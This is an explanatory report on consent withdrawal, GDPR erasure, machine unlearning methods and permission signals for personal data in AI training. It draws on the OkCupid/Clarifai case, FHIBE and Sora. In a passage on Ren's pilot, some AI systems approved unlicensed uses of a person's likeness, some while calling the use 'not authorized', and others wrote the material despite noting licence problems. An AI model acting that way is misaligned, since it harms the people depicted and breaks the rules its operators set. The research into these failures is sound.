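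The FTC filed its complaint and the settlement together on 30 March 2026, more than eleven years after the transfer. Its *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) binds Humor Rainbow, which owns and runs OkCupid, and Match Group Americas, which provides it with legal and other services. The companies neither admitted nor denied the allegations. For twenty years they may not misrepresent how they collect, use, share or delete OkCupid users' data, or what their privacy controls do. They must also keep records and report to the agency. The order requires no payment and does not require anyone to delete photographs or models.

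Clarifai was not a party to the settlement, and the agency did not accuse it of wrongdoing, probably because the case was about deception and OkCupid had made the promise to its users. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* gives a different reason, that Clarifai received the data through a request and did not initiate the transfer. That cannot be the reason, since Clarifai made the request. Under the GDPR, Clarifai would have needed its own legal basis for training, whatever OkCupid had promised.

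Clarifai deleted the material, although nothing in the complaint or the order required it to. Reuters saw a document dated 7 April in which the company certified to the agency that it had deleted the data. On 16 April it told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, that it had also deleted any models built from the photographs and had passed nothing on to anyone else. Reuters reports no reason for the deletion. The investigation probably played a part, since Clarifai addressed the certificate to the agency, but that doesn't show that the agency demanded the deletion. Trahan welcomed the news but thought the agency "should have never settled for less in the first place". A spokesman for the agency dismissed the criticism as baseless and partisan.

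The effect of the deletion is hard to judge. Clarifai did not answer Reuters' questions about how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them. A face recognition model from 2014 would have had little commercial value by 2026, so deleting one may have cost the company almost nothing. According to The Next Web, nobody knows whether other models derived from these, or copies licensed to customers, still exist. The settlement does not require OkCupid to notify the people in the photographs, so most of them have no way of learning that they were included.

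### When someone changes her mind

If every speaker agreed to training and one later withdraws consent, the training already done remains lawful, because withdrawal under Article 7(3) of the GDPR applies only to the future. The developer had that speaker's permission when the training took place, and nobody could safely act on consent if withdrawing it made past actions unlawful.

Under this rule, the hospital stops using Marta's file from the day she withdraws her consent. The rule is harder to apply to a model, because the training is in the past but people will keep running the model. If the model is anonymous, running it doesn't use her data, so her withdrawal has no further effect on it. If it still contains her data, storing and running it are new processing, which the hospital can no longer base on her consent. A model that speaks in her voice is never anonymous, so the hospital can't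 keep storing or running it after she withdraws unless it has another legal basis.

Article 17 adds a right to have data erased. It applies, among other cases, when someone withdraws consent and no other legal basis remains, when the data are no longer needed, when someone successfully objects to their use, and when the processing was unlawful. The EDPB notes that in the last case a regulator can order erasure even if nobody has asked for it. A controller that has published the data must also take reasonable steps to tell others using them about the request. The right has exceptions, including for freedom of expression, legal claims and some research.

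If the developer never asked for consent and relies on legitimate interest, Marta has no consent to withdraw, but she can object under Article 21. Unlike a withdrawal, which needs no reason and which the developer cannot refuse, an objection needs grounds and can fail. She can require the developer to restrict its use of her data while they dispute the objection. If the developer relies on a contract with her, as ReadSpeaker did with Gayanne Potter, she can neither withdraw consent nor object.

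Someone who was asked for consent can stop the use by withdrawing it, while someone who was never asked has to argue that the use should stop. That gives developers a reason not to ask. The difference is partly defensible, since legitimate interest is supposed to cover only uses that are fair to people without their agreement. But a person who was never asked may also have had no chance to refuse before training, when a refusal is easiest to honour. The EDPB suggests that developers could voluntarily offer erasure even where none of the grounds in Article 17 applies. For particularly sensitive data, the CNIL advises leaving a reasonable time between informing people and training, because their rights are technically difficult to exercise on the model itself.

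### Retraining and filtering

If a model does contain Marta's data and she is entitled to erasure, the developer has to do something about the model. In guidance from February 2025, the CNIL advised that a developer that still has the training data can remove hers and retrain the model. The developer does not have to retrain after every request, but can handle several together in the next scheduled version. It should then give its customers the new version, and it can require them by contract to replace the old one.

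Retraining a large model can be extremely expensive, and the CNIL doesn't insist on it where the burden would be disproportionate. The developer can filter the model's output instead. The CNIL would rather these filters detect and block personal data in general than rely on a blacklist of people who have complained. It accepts that cost or practical difficulty may sometimes justify refusing a request, and it considers which solutions are reasonably available to the developer. What counts as disproportionate will therefore change if machine unlearning, which removes data from a trained model, becomes cheap and reliable.

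If Marta asks for her address to be erased and the developer only filters it out of the model's output, the address is still in the model. In the EDPB's terms, a filter can make it less likely that someone obtains the address through queries, but it may not stop someone with direct access to the model from extracting it. A filter may be an acceptable stopgap for a model on the hospital's own server, but it is close to useless for one that anybody can download.

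### What deletion costs other people

Suppose several thousand stroke patients use the transcription model to make themselves understood on the telephone. Deleting it because one of ten thousand speakers withdrew consent would harm all of these patients and waste the recordings of speakers who still want to help. The EDPB tells regulators to consider the risk to the people in the data, the seriousness of the breach, the volume of data, and whether a measure is technically and financially feasible. The interests of people who depend on the model are not on that list, but the list is not exhaustive, and a regulator could hardly ignore them.

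If the transcription model has memorised nothing about Marta, she has little claim to weigh against other people's interest in keeping it, because she gave permission for the training and the model neither reveals anything about her nor speaks for her. If it has memorised her address, she has a strong claim to have the address removed, but the hospital can block it at once and remove it in the next version without depriving anyone of the service. Her claim is strongest for the voice generator, and meeting it usually causes other users little inconvenience because they can choose another voice. The conflict between one person and everyone else is therefore often milder than the phrase "deleting the model" suggests.

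The conflict between deleting a model and protecting the people who rely on it is harder to resolve when the developer never had a legal basis for most of its data. Counting users' reliance in the developer's favour would then reward it for spreading the model quickly, before any regulator could act. Yet the patients who use the model did nothing wrong, and losing it overnight might leave some of them unable to call a doctor. A regulator could bar the developer from taking on new customers and set a deletion date that leaves time to train a lawful replacement. The ninety days Everalbum was given might be enough for a photo app, but patients who depend on a medical aid could need longer.

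Even then, deletion leaves the developer with the money it has already earned, what its engineers learned, and perhaps other models they built with the first one's help. An order that covers only the original model may miss those other models, which is why the American orders refer to anything developed "in whole or in part" from the data. Read literally, that phrase could cover a long chain of later models, including some in which the disputed recordings made no noticeable difference. A regulator could sensibly order the destruction of models that depend heavily on the data and require payment for the rest. But the FTC often cannot demand payment, so it is more likely to have to choose between ordering deletion and imposing no remedy.

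## Can one person's data be taken out of a trained model?

If the hospital could remove Marta's recordings from the transcription model and leave the rest intact, it would not have to choose between her and the patients who depend on the model. Machine unlearning aims to do this by changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had never been in its training set. In *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems*, Biega and Finck (2021) wrote that one of the main obstacles to applying data protection principles to such systems was the lack of any practical way to do this without considerable expense and environmental harm. Researchers have since proposed many methods, but most do not fully meet the definition of unlearning.

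### What counts as removal

The most reliable way to remove one person's data from a trained model is to delete the data and retrain the model from scratch on the rest. Researchers compare other methods against this one.

The comparison is complicated because the program starts from random parameters and shuffles the data, so training twice on the same recordings produces two different models. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) therefore defines unlearning by comparing distributions of models. Suppose the hospital trains a model without Marta's data many times and records how often each possible model results. It then trains with her data and unlearns it the same number of times, again recording how often each model results. Unlearning is exact if the two distributions are identical.

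Inspecting the finished parameters alone cannot prove that the hospital removed Marta's data, because training with or without her data might have produced the same parameters. She needs evidence about the procedure the hospital followed.

Approximate unlearning tolerates a small difference. A common formal version uses two numbers, ε and δ, and requires that for every set S of possible models

Pr[unlearned model is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model is in S] + δ

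and that the same holds with the two models exchanged. S could be all the models that give Marta's address when someone asks for it. Suppose 1% of retrained models would do so by a lucky guess. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.000001, at most about 1.1% of unlearned models could do so. If ε and δ are both zero, unlearning is exact. However, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, point out that researchers developed nearly all the methods with such proofs for older kinds of model, such as classifiers, and that these methods do not transfer easily to generative AI.

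Pistilli and Trevelin suggest that even retraining may leave residual effects. Retraining from scratch without anything that came from Marta would leave none, but the developer may not find everything. Someone may have copied her file under another name, or an older model's imitations of her may have entered the new training set. With photographs, it isn't even clear what to look for. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a request to remove one person's pictures covers family photographs, or pictures in which she appears only in the background.

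### Retraining only part of the model

Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a way to make exact unlearning cheaper, which they call SISA training, for "sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated". It has four steps:

1. The developer divides the data into separate parts, or shards, and puts each record in only one of them.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard and passes nothing between the models.
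3. Within each shard, it adds the data in slices. It trains on the first slice, saves a copy of the parameters (a checkpoint), trains on the first two slices, saves another copy, and so on.
4. When someone uses the system, every model gives an answer and the majority wins.

If someone withdraws, the developer deletes her record and retrains only the model that used it, since the other models were not trained on her data. Retraining starts from the last checkpoint saved before the slice of data containing her record was added.

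If a developer splits one million records into 20 equal shards, one deletion requires retraining on at most 50,000 records instead of the full million. Dividing each shard into slices reduces this further, by up to a third on average.

The saving shrinks quickly when many people withdraw. If K people each have one record in a random shard, any given shard escapes all K requests with probability 0.95^K. The average number of shards that the developer has to retrain is therefore

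20 × (1 − 0.95^K)

With 20 shards, ten withdrawals affect about 8 of them. A hundred affect about 19.9, so the developer has to retrain practically everything. In their experiments, Bourtoule and colleagues found that the benefit of sharding disappears once there are about three times as many withdrawals as shards. For 20 shards, that is 60 withdrawals, which affect about 19 shards.

If the developer instead handled each request as it arrived, a hundred requests would mean processing about five million records. That is far less than a hundred full retrainings, but five times as much as waiting and retraining everything once. SISA is therefore most useful to a developer who gets few requests and wants to act on each one promptly. Bourtoule and colleagues expect around one request per million records, based on figures from Google about the right to be forgotten. People might withdraw more often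 from a model that can copy their voices, especially after a news report about it.

The hospital would also have to keep each speaker's recordings in a single shard. If it scattered Marta's two hundred sentences at random over 20 shards, her withdrawal alone would affect nearly every shard.

Each model learns from less data, which makes it less accurate. In tests by Bourtoule and colleagues with 20 shards and 50 slices, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on two simple tasks, one of which was recognising digits in photographs of house numbers. Retraining was 4.6 times faster on one and 2.5 times faster on the other. On ImageNet, a large collection of pictures in 1,000 categories, retraining was only 1.36 times faster, and the share of pictures for which the right category was among the system's top five guesses fell by 19 points. Starting from a model already trained on public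 data reduced such losses considerably, but SISA then cannot remove anyone whose data is in that first model.

Developers can't add SISA to a model they have already trained in the ordinary way. Bogen and colleagues give the largest Llama 3 model as an example and note that these methods are very expensive at that scale anyway. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) mentions SISA only as a possible inspiration for future work on language models.

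### Adjusting a finished language model

Most research on removing data from large language models looks for ways to avoid retraining. The developer assembles a "forget set", such as every passage that contains Marta's address, and usually a "retain set" of other text that the model should handle as well as before.

The most direct method, gradient ascent, runs the training routine in reverse, so that each step raises the loss on the forget set:

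θ_new = θ + η∇L_forget(θ)

The model gets steadily worse at predicting the address. But the loss has no upper limit, so too many training steps make the model worse at everything. Developers often add ordinary training on the retain set to prevent this. Another method, negative preference optimisation, resembles the training that makes chatbots more likely to give good answers than bad ones. It treats the forget set as bad answers and makes the model less likely to produce them. Knowledge editing replaces one fact with another, so that the model gives a different address. Developers can also train the model to say "I don't know", or disrupt its internal signals whenever the subject comes up.

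*Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) objects to calling such methods unlearning when nobody has shown that the result resembles a model retrained without the data. A retrained model may still get some answers about that data partly right, because it can work them out from other data, so the lowest possible score on those questions is not always the best one. A model that had never seen Marta's file would probably treat a question about her like a question about any stranger. If a model refuses only when someone mentions her name, the refusal suggests that it still holds information about her.

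They also point out that a model can lose its training examples but keep the skill it learned from them. In their example, a developer trains a model on worked mathematical solutions without authorisation, then makes it fail on those particular problems. If the model still solves similar problems because of what it learned from the solutions, the data still influences it.

### How well does the forgetting last?

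Two benchmarks from 2024, TOFU and MUSE, shaped how researchers test these methods. TOFU trains a model on facts about invented authors and then tests whether it can be made to forget some of them. Because the authors don't exist, the model cannot have learned about them elsewhere. MUSE has six criteria, including whether the model still repeats passages word for word, whether it can still answer questions about their content, and whether an attacker can tell that they were in the training data. Both benchmarks include a comparison with a model retrained without the data to be forgotten. But Yoon and colleagues found that some later studies used TOFU without that comparison and counted any failure to reproduce the answer as success, which rewards a model for refusing to answer.

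Training a model on the data before trying to remove it guarantees that there is something to forget. However, according to *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026), this extra training changes what the model knew before. A method that removes recently learned data may therefore work less well on, for example, an address the model learned during its original training.

Later studies tested whether the forgetting lasts. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) used Yi-6B, a language model with six billion parameters, and a forget set of scientific abstracts and computer code. The mildest version of gradient ascent tested lowered the model's accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to 65.4%, but also lowered its accuracy on the retain set from 65.5% to 54.0%. Negative preference optimisation did less damage but also removed less, leaving accuracy on the forget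 set at about 76%.

They then trained the unlearned models briefly on the forget set again, and a single pass often brought accuracy back to about 77%. A model that had never seen the abstracts would also learn something from training on them, so this result alone does not prove that the data had stayed in the model. But training on other data, even unrelated data, also restored some of the lost performance, though more slowly. That is harder to explain unless much of the information that seemed to have been removed was still in the model.

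Recovery can also happen without an attacker. Yoon and colleagues cite research in which rewording a question or asking it in another language brought back supposedly forgotten content. Quantisation, which rounds a model's parameters to save memory, did the same. People routinely quantise models they download.

Developers also have to handle one request after another. When Xu and colleagues processed up to a hundred in sequence, some methods ruined the model's performance on everything, and in some runs further training could not repair the damage. In one case, though, the forgetting seemed permanent and confined to the target, so this kind of forgetting may not be impossible. Researchers are also making recovery tests a routine part of evaluation. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), a framework for models that handle pictures and text, lets them test twelve unlearning methods on the usual benchmarks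 and against attempts to recover the data.

For now, a developer that has used one of these methods can tell Marta that ordinary users are less likely to see her data, but should not say the data is gone.

### Forgetting a voice

Retraining from scratch, the standard for removal, does little to protect a voice. In *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested VoiceBox, a speech model that can imitate someone from a short recording. They chose ten speakers from its training data and scored how closely the model's imitations resembled them, with higher scores meaning a closer match. The original model scored 0.708, and a version retrained from scratch without those speakers scored 0.687, because the model can imitate people whose voices were not in its training data.

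Kim and colleagues therefore trained the model not to imitate those ten people. When the original VoiceBox gets text without a recording, it reads the text in a random voice. They used these random voices as the training target whenever the model received a recording of one of the ten, while still training it to imitate other speakers well. The score for the ten fell to 0.169, about what two different people would get, while the score for other speakers fell only from 0.649 to 0.631. The method also worked for a speaker who had not been in the training data.

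This result may depend on the model. In *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard*, Lee, Shin and Lee (2026) applied the same method to another speech model, F5-TTS. It took 430 hours on two graphics processors and lowered the score only from 0.657 to 0.510. Their own method needs no training. The operator keeps a list of people who have opted out, with a recording of each. When someone tries to clone one of these voices, the program compares the model's internal signals for that voice with the average for thirty other speakers and subtracts most of what is distinctive. This lowered the score to 0.477, and from 0.668 to 0.488 for people outside the training data. Handling a new request this way takes little work, but the output still resembles the person's voice a good deal, and anyone running the model on their own computer can skip the subtraction.

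Kim and colleagues also mention that blocking one voice may block other people who sound like it. If Marta's sister needs a speech device after an illness, the device could be unable to reproduce her own voice.

### Removal and suppression

The voice experiments illustrate Bogen and colleagues' central argument that people use "unlearning" for two different goals. Removal means that the data no longer influences the model's parameters, while suppression means that the model no longer produces certain content, and achieving one does not achieve the other.

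Suppressing information may leave it in the model, and a model may still produce something very similar after the information is removed. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image model trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. It can still draw Mickey Mouse because people shared photographs of him taken at places such as Disney World.

An output filter is a simple form of suppression. A separate program checks what the model produces and blocks anything that matches a list or that a classifier flags. A filter for Marta's address may miss the address when it is spelled out letter by letter. A filter for her voice needs a sample of her voice for comparison. Bogen and colleagues note that the operator may therefore have to keep the information the person wanted deleted.

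They also write that output suppression might not be a relevant remedy when the complaint is about using data without consent. That seems right for training. If Marta withdraws her consent to training, the hospital should delete her recordings, leave them out of future models, and remove anything about her that the current model has memorised. Blocking certain outputs does none of this. But withdrawal applies only to the future, so she can't demand exact unlearning, which would also undo every tiny effect her recordings had on how the model handles vowels. Exact unlearning better fits a case where the developer never had permission, because it takes away what the developer gained from her data.

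If Marta withdraws her permission to imitate her voice, the hospital should delete the settings that reproduce it. The hospital also has to block attempts to imitate her with a general speech model, because such a model could still copy her voice from a voicemail greeting.

### Designing for withdrawal

Developers have better options if they plan for withdrawal before training.

Differential privacy limits each person's influence in advance. Take any two datasets that differ only in whether they include Marta's data. For every set S of possible models, training must satisfy

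Pr[model trained with her is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[model trained without her is in S] + δ

and the same with the two exchanged. The formula is nearly the same as the one for approximate unlearning, but here the developer meets the condition during training and does nothing when she withdraws. The usual technique is to cap how far any one person's data can move the parameters in a single step, and then to add random noise that hides most of what remains.

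Bourtoule and colleagues do not accept differential privacy as a substitute for unlearning. A person's data still has some influence unless ε is zero, and with ε at zero the model could not learn anything from anyone. Their objection matters to a person who doesn't want to contribute at all, but less to someone worried about her address, because with a small ε the model is hardly more likely to reveal it than if she had never taken part.

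The guarantee depends on what the developer counts as one unit. If ε is 0.1 for each sentence and Marta recorded two hundred, the limit for all her data together is 20, which is practically no limit. A developer should therefore set ε per person. Even with ε at 0.1 per person, the combined limit for a hundred people who withdraw is 10, and e^10 is about 22,000. Each person is still protected individually, but the model may be very different from one trained without the group. The noise also makes the model less accurate, particularly for unusual speakers, because it hides patterns that only a few people share. This matters for a transcription model for stroke patients, which needs to learn from such speakers.

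Another design keeps personal data out of the model. The developer trains the model on other material and puts the personal data in a searchable store. When a user asks a question, the program looks up the relevant records and gives them to the model along with the question. If Marta withdraws, the hospital deletes her record, and later searches cannot find it. The hospital also has to delete backups and saved answers, which is ordinary database work. This design suits facts, such as a patient's history, and it could suit a speech device that reads a short sample of its owner's voice from the store each time it speaks. It does not help a model learn to understand slurred speech, because that skill has to come from training.

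Training a separate module on each contributor's data makes it possible to remove that data's contribution later. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) starts with a language model trained on public text. Each contributing organisation copies part of the model, called an expert, and trains the copy on its own data while the public part stays fixed, so it never has to hand over the data. The developers then join the experts into one model, where a component called the router selects which experts process each piece of text. An organisation can withdraw by having its expert and the matching row of the router deleted.

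Shi and colleagues combined seven such experts with the public model, which raised the average score on 31 tasks from 42.4 to 52.4. In a smaller comparison with three added experts, FlexOlmo scored 47.8, while a similar model trained on all the data together scored 46.3 with the same amount of computing and 51.5 with twice as much. When the researchers removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and changed little on other tasks.

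The paper states that removing a module guarantees complete removal of its data. That holds for the basic design, but an optional last step adjusts the whole router on public text that resembles the private datasets. Classifiers trained on the private data select that text. If an organisation leaves after this step, its data could still have a faint influence on the rest of the router.

The bigger limitation for Marta is that each module belongs to an organisation. If the hospital contributed one module trained on several thousand patients, removing it would remove all of their data. A separate module for each patient is hardly realistic with only two hundred sentences per patient. The hospital could instead retrain its own module without Marta's data and leave the other modules unchanged, which is similar to SISA and takes much less computation than retraining the entire model.

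A module can also leak its training data while it is in use. Shi and colleagues gave the model the openings of 10,000 mathematical documents and checked whether it could continue them almost word for word. With the mathematics expert included, it did so for 0.7% of the documents. The public model, which had never seen them, did so for 0.1%, presumably because some openings have an obvious continuation. For sensitive data, Shi and colleagues recommend training the module with differential privacy.

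Separate modules can also let a developer choose what to publish. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a way to concentrate dangerous knowledge in a few expert modules during training, so that the developer can keep the full model for authorised users and release a version without those modules. Removing them matched the strongest alternatives only after a light clean-up with an ordinary unlearning method, which suggests that some of the knowledge was stored elsewhere in the model. A hospital could try the same with patients' data, but FlexOlmo's approach of training each module separately gives a firmer guarantee of removal.

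Developers should leave such a module out before release, because removing it later does not change copies that people have already downloaded. Only differential privacy protects people in those copies, because its limit took effect during training.

| Method | What it removes | Guarantee | Cost | Does it reach copies already distributed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | All influence of the data that the developer finds and deletes | Exact | A full training run | No |
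| SISA | The same | Exact | Retraining the affected shards; lower accuracy, especially on complex tasks | No |
| Gradient ascent, preference training, editing | Some of the model's tendency to produce the data | Usually none, only test results | A little extra training; possible damage to other abilities | No |
| Voice unlearning | Some or most of the ability to imitate one speaker | None, only measured similarity | From no training to hundreds of hours; may affect similar voices | No |
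| Output filter | Nothing from the model; it blocks some outputs | None | Low, but the operator may have to keep the data it blocks | No |
| Differential privacy | Nothing afterwards; it limits each person's influence in advance | The (ε, δ) limit, which weakens for groups | Lower accuracy, especially for unusual people | Yes, the limit holds in every copy |
| Searchable store | The person's record | Complete, if no model was trained on the record and no backups remain | A search at every use; cannot teach the model new skills | No, if others have copied the store |
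| Separable modules | A whole module and everyone in it | Complete in the basic design | A larger model; loss of the module's abilities, or retraining it | No |

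## Can permission travel with the data so that each stage can check it?

An engineer can leave Marta's recordings out of a model, or remove the module that contains them, only if he knows that she has refused or withdrawn consent. The engineer who found her file two years later had only a note that a stroke patient had agreed to be recorded for research. He would need to know who agreed, to which use, for how long, and whether the consent still stands. A useful record might read: "Speaker 0417, research on speech after stroke at this hospital, until 2030, no imitation of her voice."

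The hospital can write most of this record into the file, because it describes what Marta agreed to on one day. But her consent may change at any time, so the file also needs a link to a register that shows whether it still stands, much as a dynamic consent website shows a participant's current choices. Somebody has to keep the register running for as long as copies of the file exist. The record also needs the number so that the hospital can find Marta's file if she withdraws, without every recipient learning who she is.

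### What a website can declare

Websites already use a much simpler signal, a text file called robots.txt. In it, a site's operator lists the pages that crawlers, the programs that copy web pages, should not fetch. The file applies only to collection, so an operator cannot let a crawler fetch a page for a search engine but forbid training on that page, unless the company running the crawler uses a separate one for each purpose.

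The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, is trying to add that distinction. Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, a draft standard, define three kinds of use:

- "train-ai" is using a file to change the parameters of a generative model;
- "ai-use" is giving a file to a generative model as input, unless the user supplied it directly;
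- "search" is using a file to direct people to its original location.

An operator who wants visitors from search engines but no AI training would write "train-ai=n, search=y". Any use the operator leaves out counts as "unknown". If two statements about the same file conflict, the refusal applies.

These categories leave large gaps for personal data. "Train-ai" excludes models that people use only for non-generative tasks, so refusing it would not cover a company like Clearview that trains face recognition on photographs. "Ai-use" excludes files that users supply, so it would not cover a stranger who uploads Marta's voicemail greeting to a voice cloner. The working group has not settled whether giving a file's web address counts as supplying it. No category covers imitating a person or publishing the result. One proposal, still open, would extend the standard to distribution by requiring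 developers who release a model to pass on the preferences attached to its training files, or to state which uses of the model are consistent with them.

Keller and Thomson also point out that a preference in robots.txt shows only that it came from a server. If the website of the friend who photographed Marta at a party allows training, that may be his choice or his hosting company's. Neither that preference nor his open licence is Marta's permission. The rule that a refusal takes precedence would help her if she could attach her own statement, but she has no access to his server. Recipients could also ignore any preference unless a law or contract required them to follow it.

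Progress has been slow. A first attempt to agree on the text failed, and IETF's *Session Summary* (2025) describes the group as "back to square one" that November, with new milestones for August 2026. By March 2026 the chairs had removed many of the contentious terms. The August draft by Keller and Thomson had only two categories. The September draft added "ai-use" but still carries a warning that it does not reflect consensus. In November, members of the IETF mailing list were discussing who is bound by a reading of robots.txt and for how long, and the group was considering another meeting in February 2027.

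### Where a file came from

A provenance record is part of the file, so it can in principle stay with a picture through all four stages. Under the main standard, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a camera or editing program lists how it made or changed the picture and adds a cryptographic signature tied to the content. If someone alters the picture or the list without signing again, the signature no longer matches.

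Even a perfect record of this kind is evidence of a picture's origin, not of anyone's permission. A deepfake of Marta could carry a truthful, correctly signed record that an AI model generated it. The records are also imperfect. Ren cites Golaszewski and colleagues, who argue that the C2PA specifications fall short of their own security goals. Ren also cites Nemecek and colleagues, who show that a valid record can omit that AI made a picture even when a watermark in the pixels reveals it.

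### Can AI systems tell permission from provenance?

Ren's November 2026 pilot, the one in which several systems approved an advertisement with an unlicensed synthetic portrait, tested whether AI systems keep permission and provenance apart. Ren treats consent to the use of a likeness as something that people have to keep managing, and proposes five controls:

- scope, which means checking each use against the purpose, channel, duration and form that the person permitted;
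- provenance, which means tracing the file and its changes to a recorded origin;
- attribution, which means telling later users that AI made the file and who holds rights in it;
- settlement, which means recording each use and matching it to the agreed payment;
- revocation, which means that the person can narrow or withdraw permission and that later requests then fail.

The pilot tested scope, provenance and revocation in 1,014 runs on ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Qwen and Kimi, using pictures of one consenting person, Ren. In each run, a fictional company wanted to use a picture in a conference programme or a skincare advertisement. The prompt included a licence record. In some runs, permission was granted, granted only for the other purpose, refused, withdrawn or missing. In others, the company merely claimed that the subject had agreed verbally.

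Most prompts also contained a rule that a real person's likeness could be used only if that person's authorisation for the stated purpose was valid at the time of the request. In those runs, the system had to allow the use, block it or ask for verification. In the runs without the rule, Ren asked the system to write a caption and instructions for generating the picture, and counted doing so as compliance.

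| Licence record | Record of the image's origin | Rule stated? | Approved or complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Various, none valid | No | Yes | 0 of 540 |
| Various, none valid | No | No | 12 of 75 |
| Missing | No | Yes | 0 of 29 |
| Missing | Yes | Yes | 5 of 30 |
| Missing | Yes, and it named the company as the file's copyright holder | Yes | 8 of 30 |
| Refused | Yes | Yes | 0 of 30 |
| Missing | Yes | No | 16 of 30 |

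Once the systems had the rule, they read clear licence records correctly. In the main set of tests, they allowed all 60 authorised requests and never approved a use under a licence that was withdrawn or covered another purpose. Without the rule, ChatGPT accounted for nine of the twelve failures, each time noting the problem with the licence but writing the material anyway. No system in that set of runs complied when the subject had refused or withdrawn consent.

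All 13 errors with the rule in place came from the reasoning that an AI-generated image does not show a real person. In nine of them, the system allowed the use in the same answer that marked it "not authorized". This reasoning is worrying because the EU's AI Act requires machine-readable marks on certain AI-generated content. If a system takes such a mark to mean that nobody's permission is needed, labelling a deepfake correctly makes it easier to use. Ren suggests stating in the rule that it covers every depiction of an identifiable person, and identifying whose likeness a picture shows before considering its origin.

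The pilot shows that this mistake happens but not how often. Every picture shows Ren, and only one was AI-generated, so the systems might treat another face or another generator's output differently. The 540 runs without an error came from 48 different prompts, each run three times on two or five systems, so they amount to far fewer than 540 independent tests. The licence and origin records were text in the prompt, so no system had to verify a signature or detect a forged licence. No system generated a picture either. Ren alone finalised the scoring of the runs without the rule, and is involved in a commercial project on licensing artists' likenesses.

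### Sony's paid volunteers

The Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) is a real example of a dataset with separate permissions. Sony AI released it in 2025 so that developers could test whether vision systems work equally well for different groups of people. It contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries or areas (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025, *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*). Sony required its suppliers to pay participants at least the local minimum wage for their time, and the median payment to the people in the pictures was twelve times that minimum.

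Everyone pictured in Sony's FHIBE dataset signed a form agreeing to publication and to the stated uses. According to the *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025), users may test models on the images but may train on them only to develop methods for detecting or reducing bias. Users also may not redistribute the images or try to identify anyone. Unlike the faces in the Flickr collection that IBM drew on, these faces therefore did not become general training material when they were published. Sony also warned participants that someone might misuse their pictures for deepfakes.

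If a participant withdraws, Sony promises to act within 30 days. It removes the pictures, uploads a new version of the dataset and emails everyone who downloaded the old version, asking them to delete it. Where possible, it adds a picture of a similar person to keep the dataset balanced. The participant keeps the payment. Withdrawal does not affect software or publications that others have already derived from the pictures. Sony told participants this before they signed, because consent to something permanent is invalid if it rests on a false promise that it can be undone.

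Sony spent about $308,500 collecting 28,703 images and another $450,000 on quality checks, legal services and a data platform. That comes to roughly $74 for each published picture, not counting the work of 25 researchers, engineers and managers. Problems with consent or copyright forms made 5,855 of the images, about a fifth, unusable.

Sony also had trouble establishing who had agreed. It removed 3,848 images because it suspected that people had submitted pictures of someone else. Xiang and colleagues think that fair pay may have encouraged this, since suppliers offered more for groups that were hard to recruit. After these removals, they searched more closely for 400 of the remaining 2,017 people and found pictures of 14 of them online. At that rate, there would be fifty or sixty more among the rest. A picture online does not prove fraud, but if someone else signed the form, it does not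 show that the person pictured agreed.

FHIBE has since moved to another platform, Mozilla Data Collective. In an undated notice, Sony AI ended the licences of everyone who had downloaded the dataset from its own site and told them to delete their copies. Sony AI could contact them because it had recorded who downloaded the pictures, but it does not track what they do with the files, so it has to trust them to delete them.

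### Sora's likeness controls

OpenAI's video app Sora, launched in September 2025, checked permission at the generation stage. A user could scan her face and generate realistic videos of herself, as iAfrica describes. She could keep her likeness to herself, share it with people she approved or let everyone use it. She could also withdraw access later and remove any video that included her, even another user's unpublished draft. OpenAI first called these likenesses "cameos" and later "characters".

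This design handles withdrawal better than FHIBE's because every request goes through OpenAI's servers. If Marta changed her setting on Monday, the app could refuse a stranger's request on Tuesday without anyone having to contact the stranger.

However, the setting protected people only when a user went through the likeness feature. Users also made videos of Michael Jackson, Martin Luther King Jr. and the children's television host Mister Rogers, who were all dead and had never scanned their faces. Scripps News reports that OpenAI restricted videos of public figures only after their families' estates and an actors' union protested. A general rule like the one in Ren's pilot would have required permission for a likeness however the user asked for it. Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator, civil society critiques lack of redress* that civil society groups also criticised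 the lack of redress for people harmed by Sora videos.

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close Sora (AP, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that the company wanted to narrow its focus and that Sora used a lot of computing power, so the likeness controls were apparently not the reason. The app and website closed on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 24 September as the closing date for the version that other companies could build into their products. Users could export the videos they had made, and OpenAI plans to delete the rest of their data.

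The closure stopped new Sora videos of people who had let others use their likeness. But it also removed the page where they could find and delete the old ones, while the creators of those videos could keep their exported copies.

### How copies lose the record

FHIBE's permissions are in a licence and Sora's were in an account, so someone who finds a stray copy of a picture or video has no record to check. A C2PA record is stored in the file but separately from the pixels, so a screenshot doesn't include it. Playing a voice recording aloud and re-recording it also loses the record. People sometimes remove such information for good reasons, as Sony did when it stripped the camera data from FHIBE's pictures to protect the people in them.

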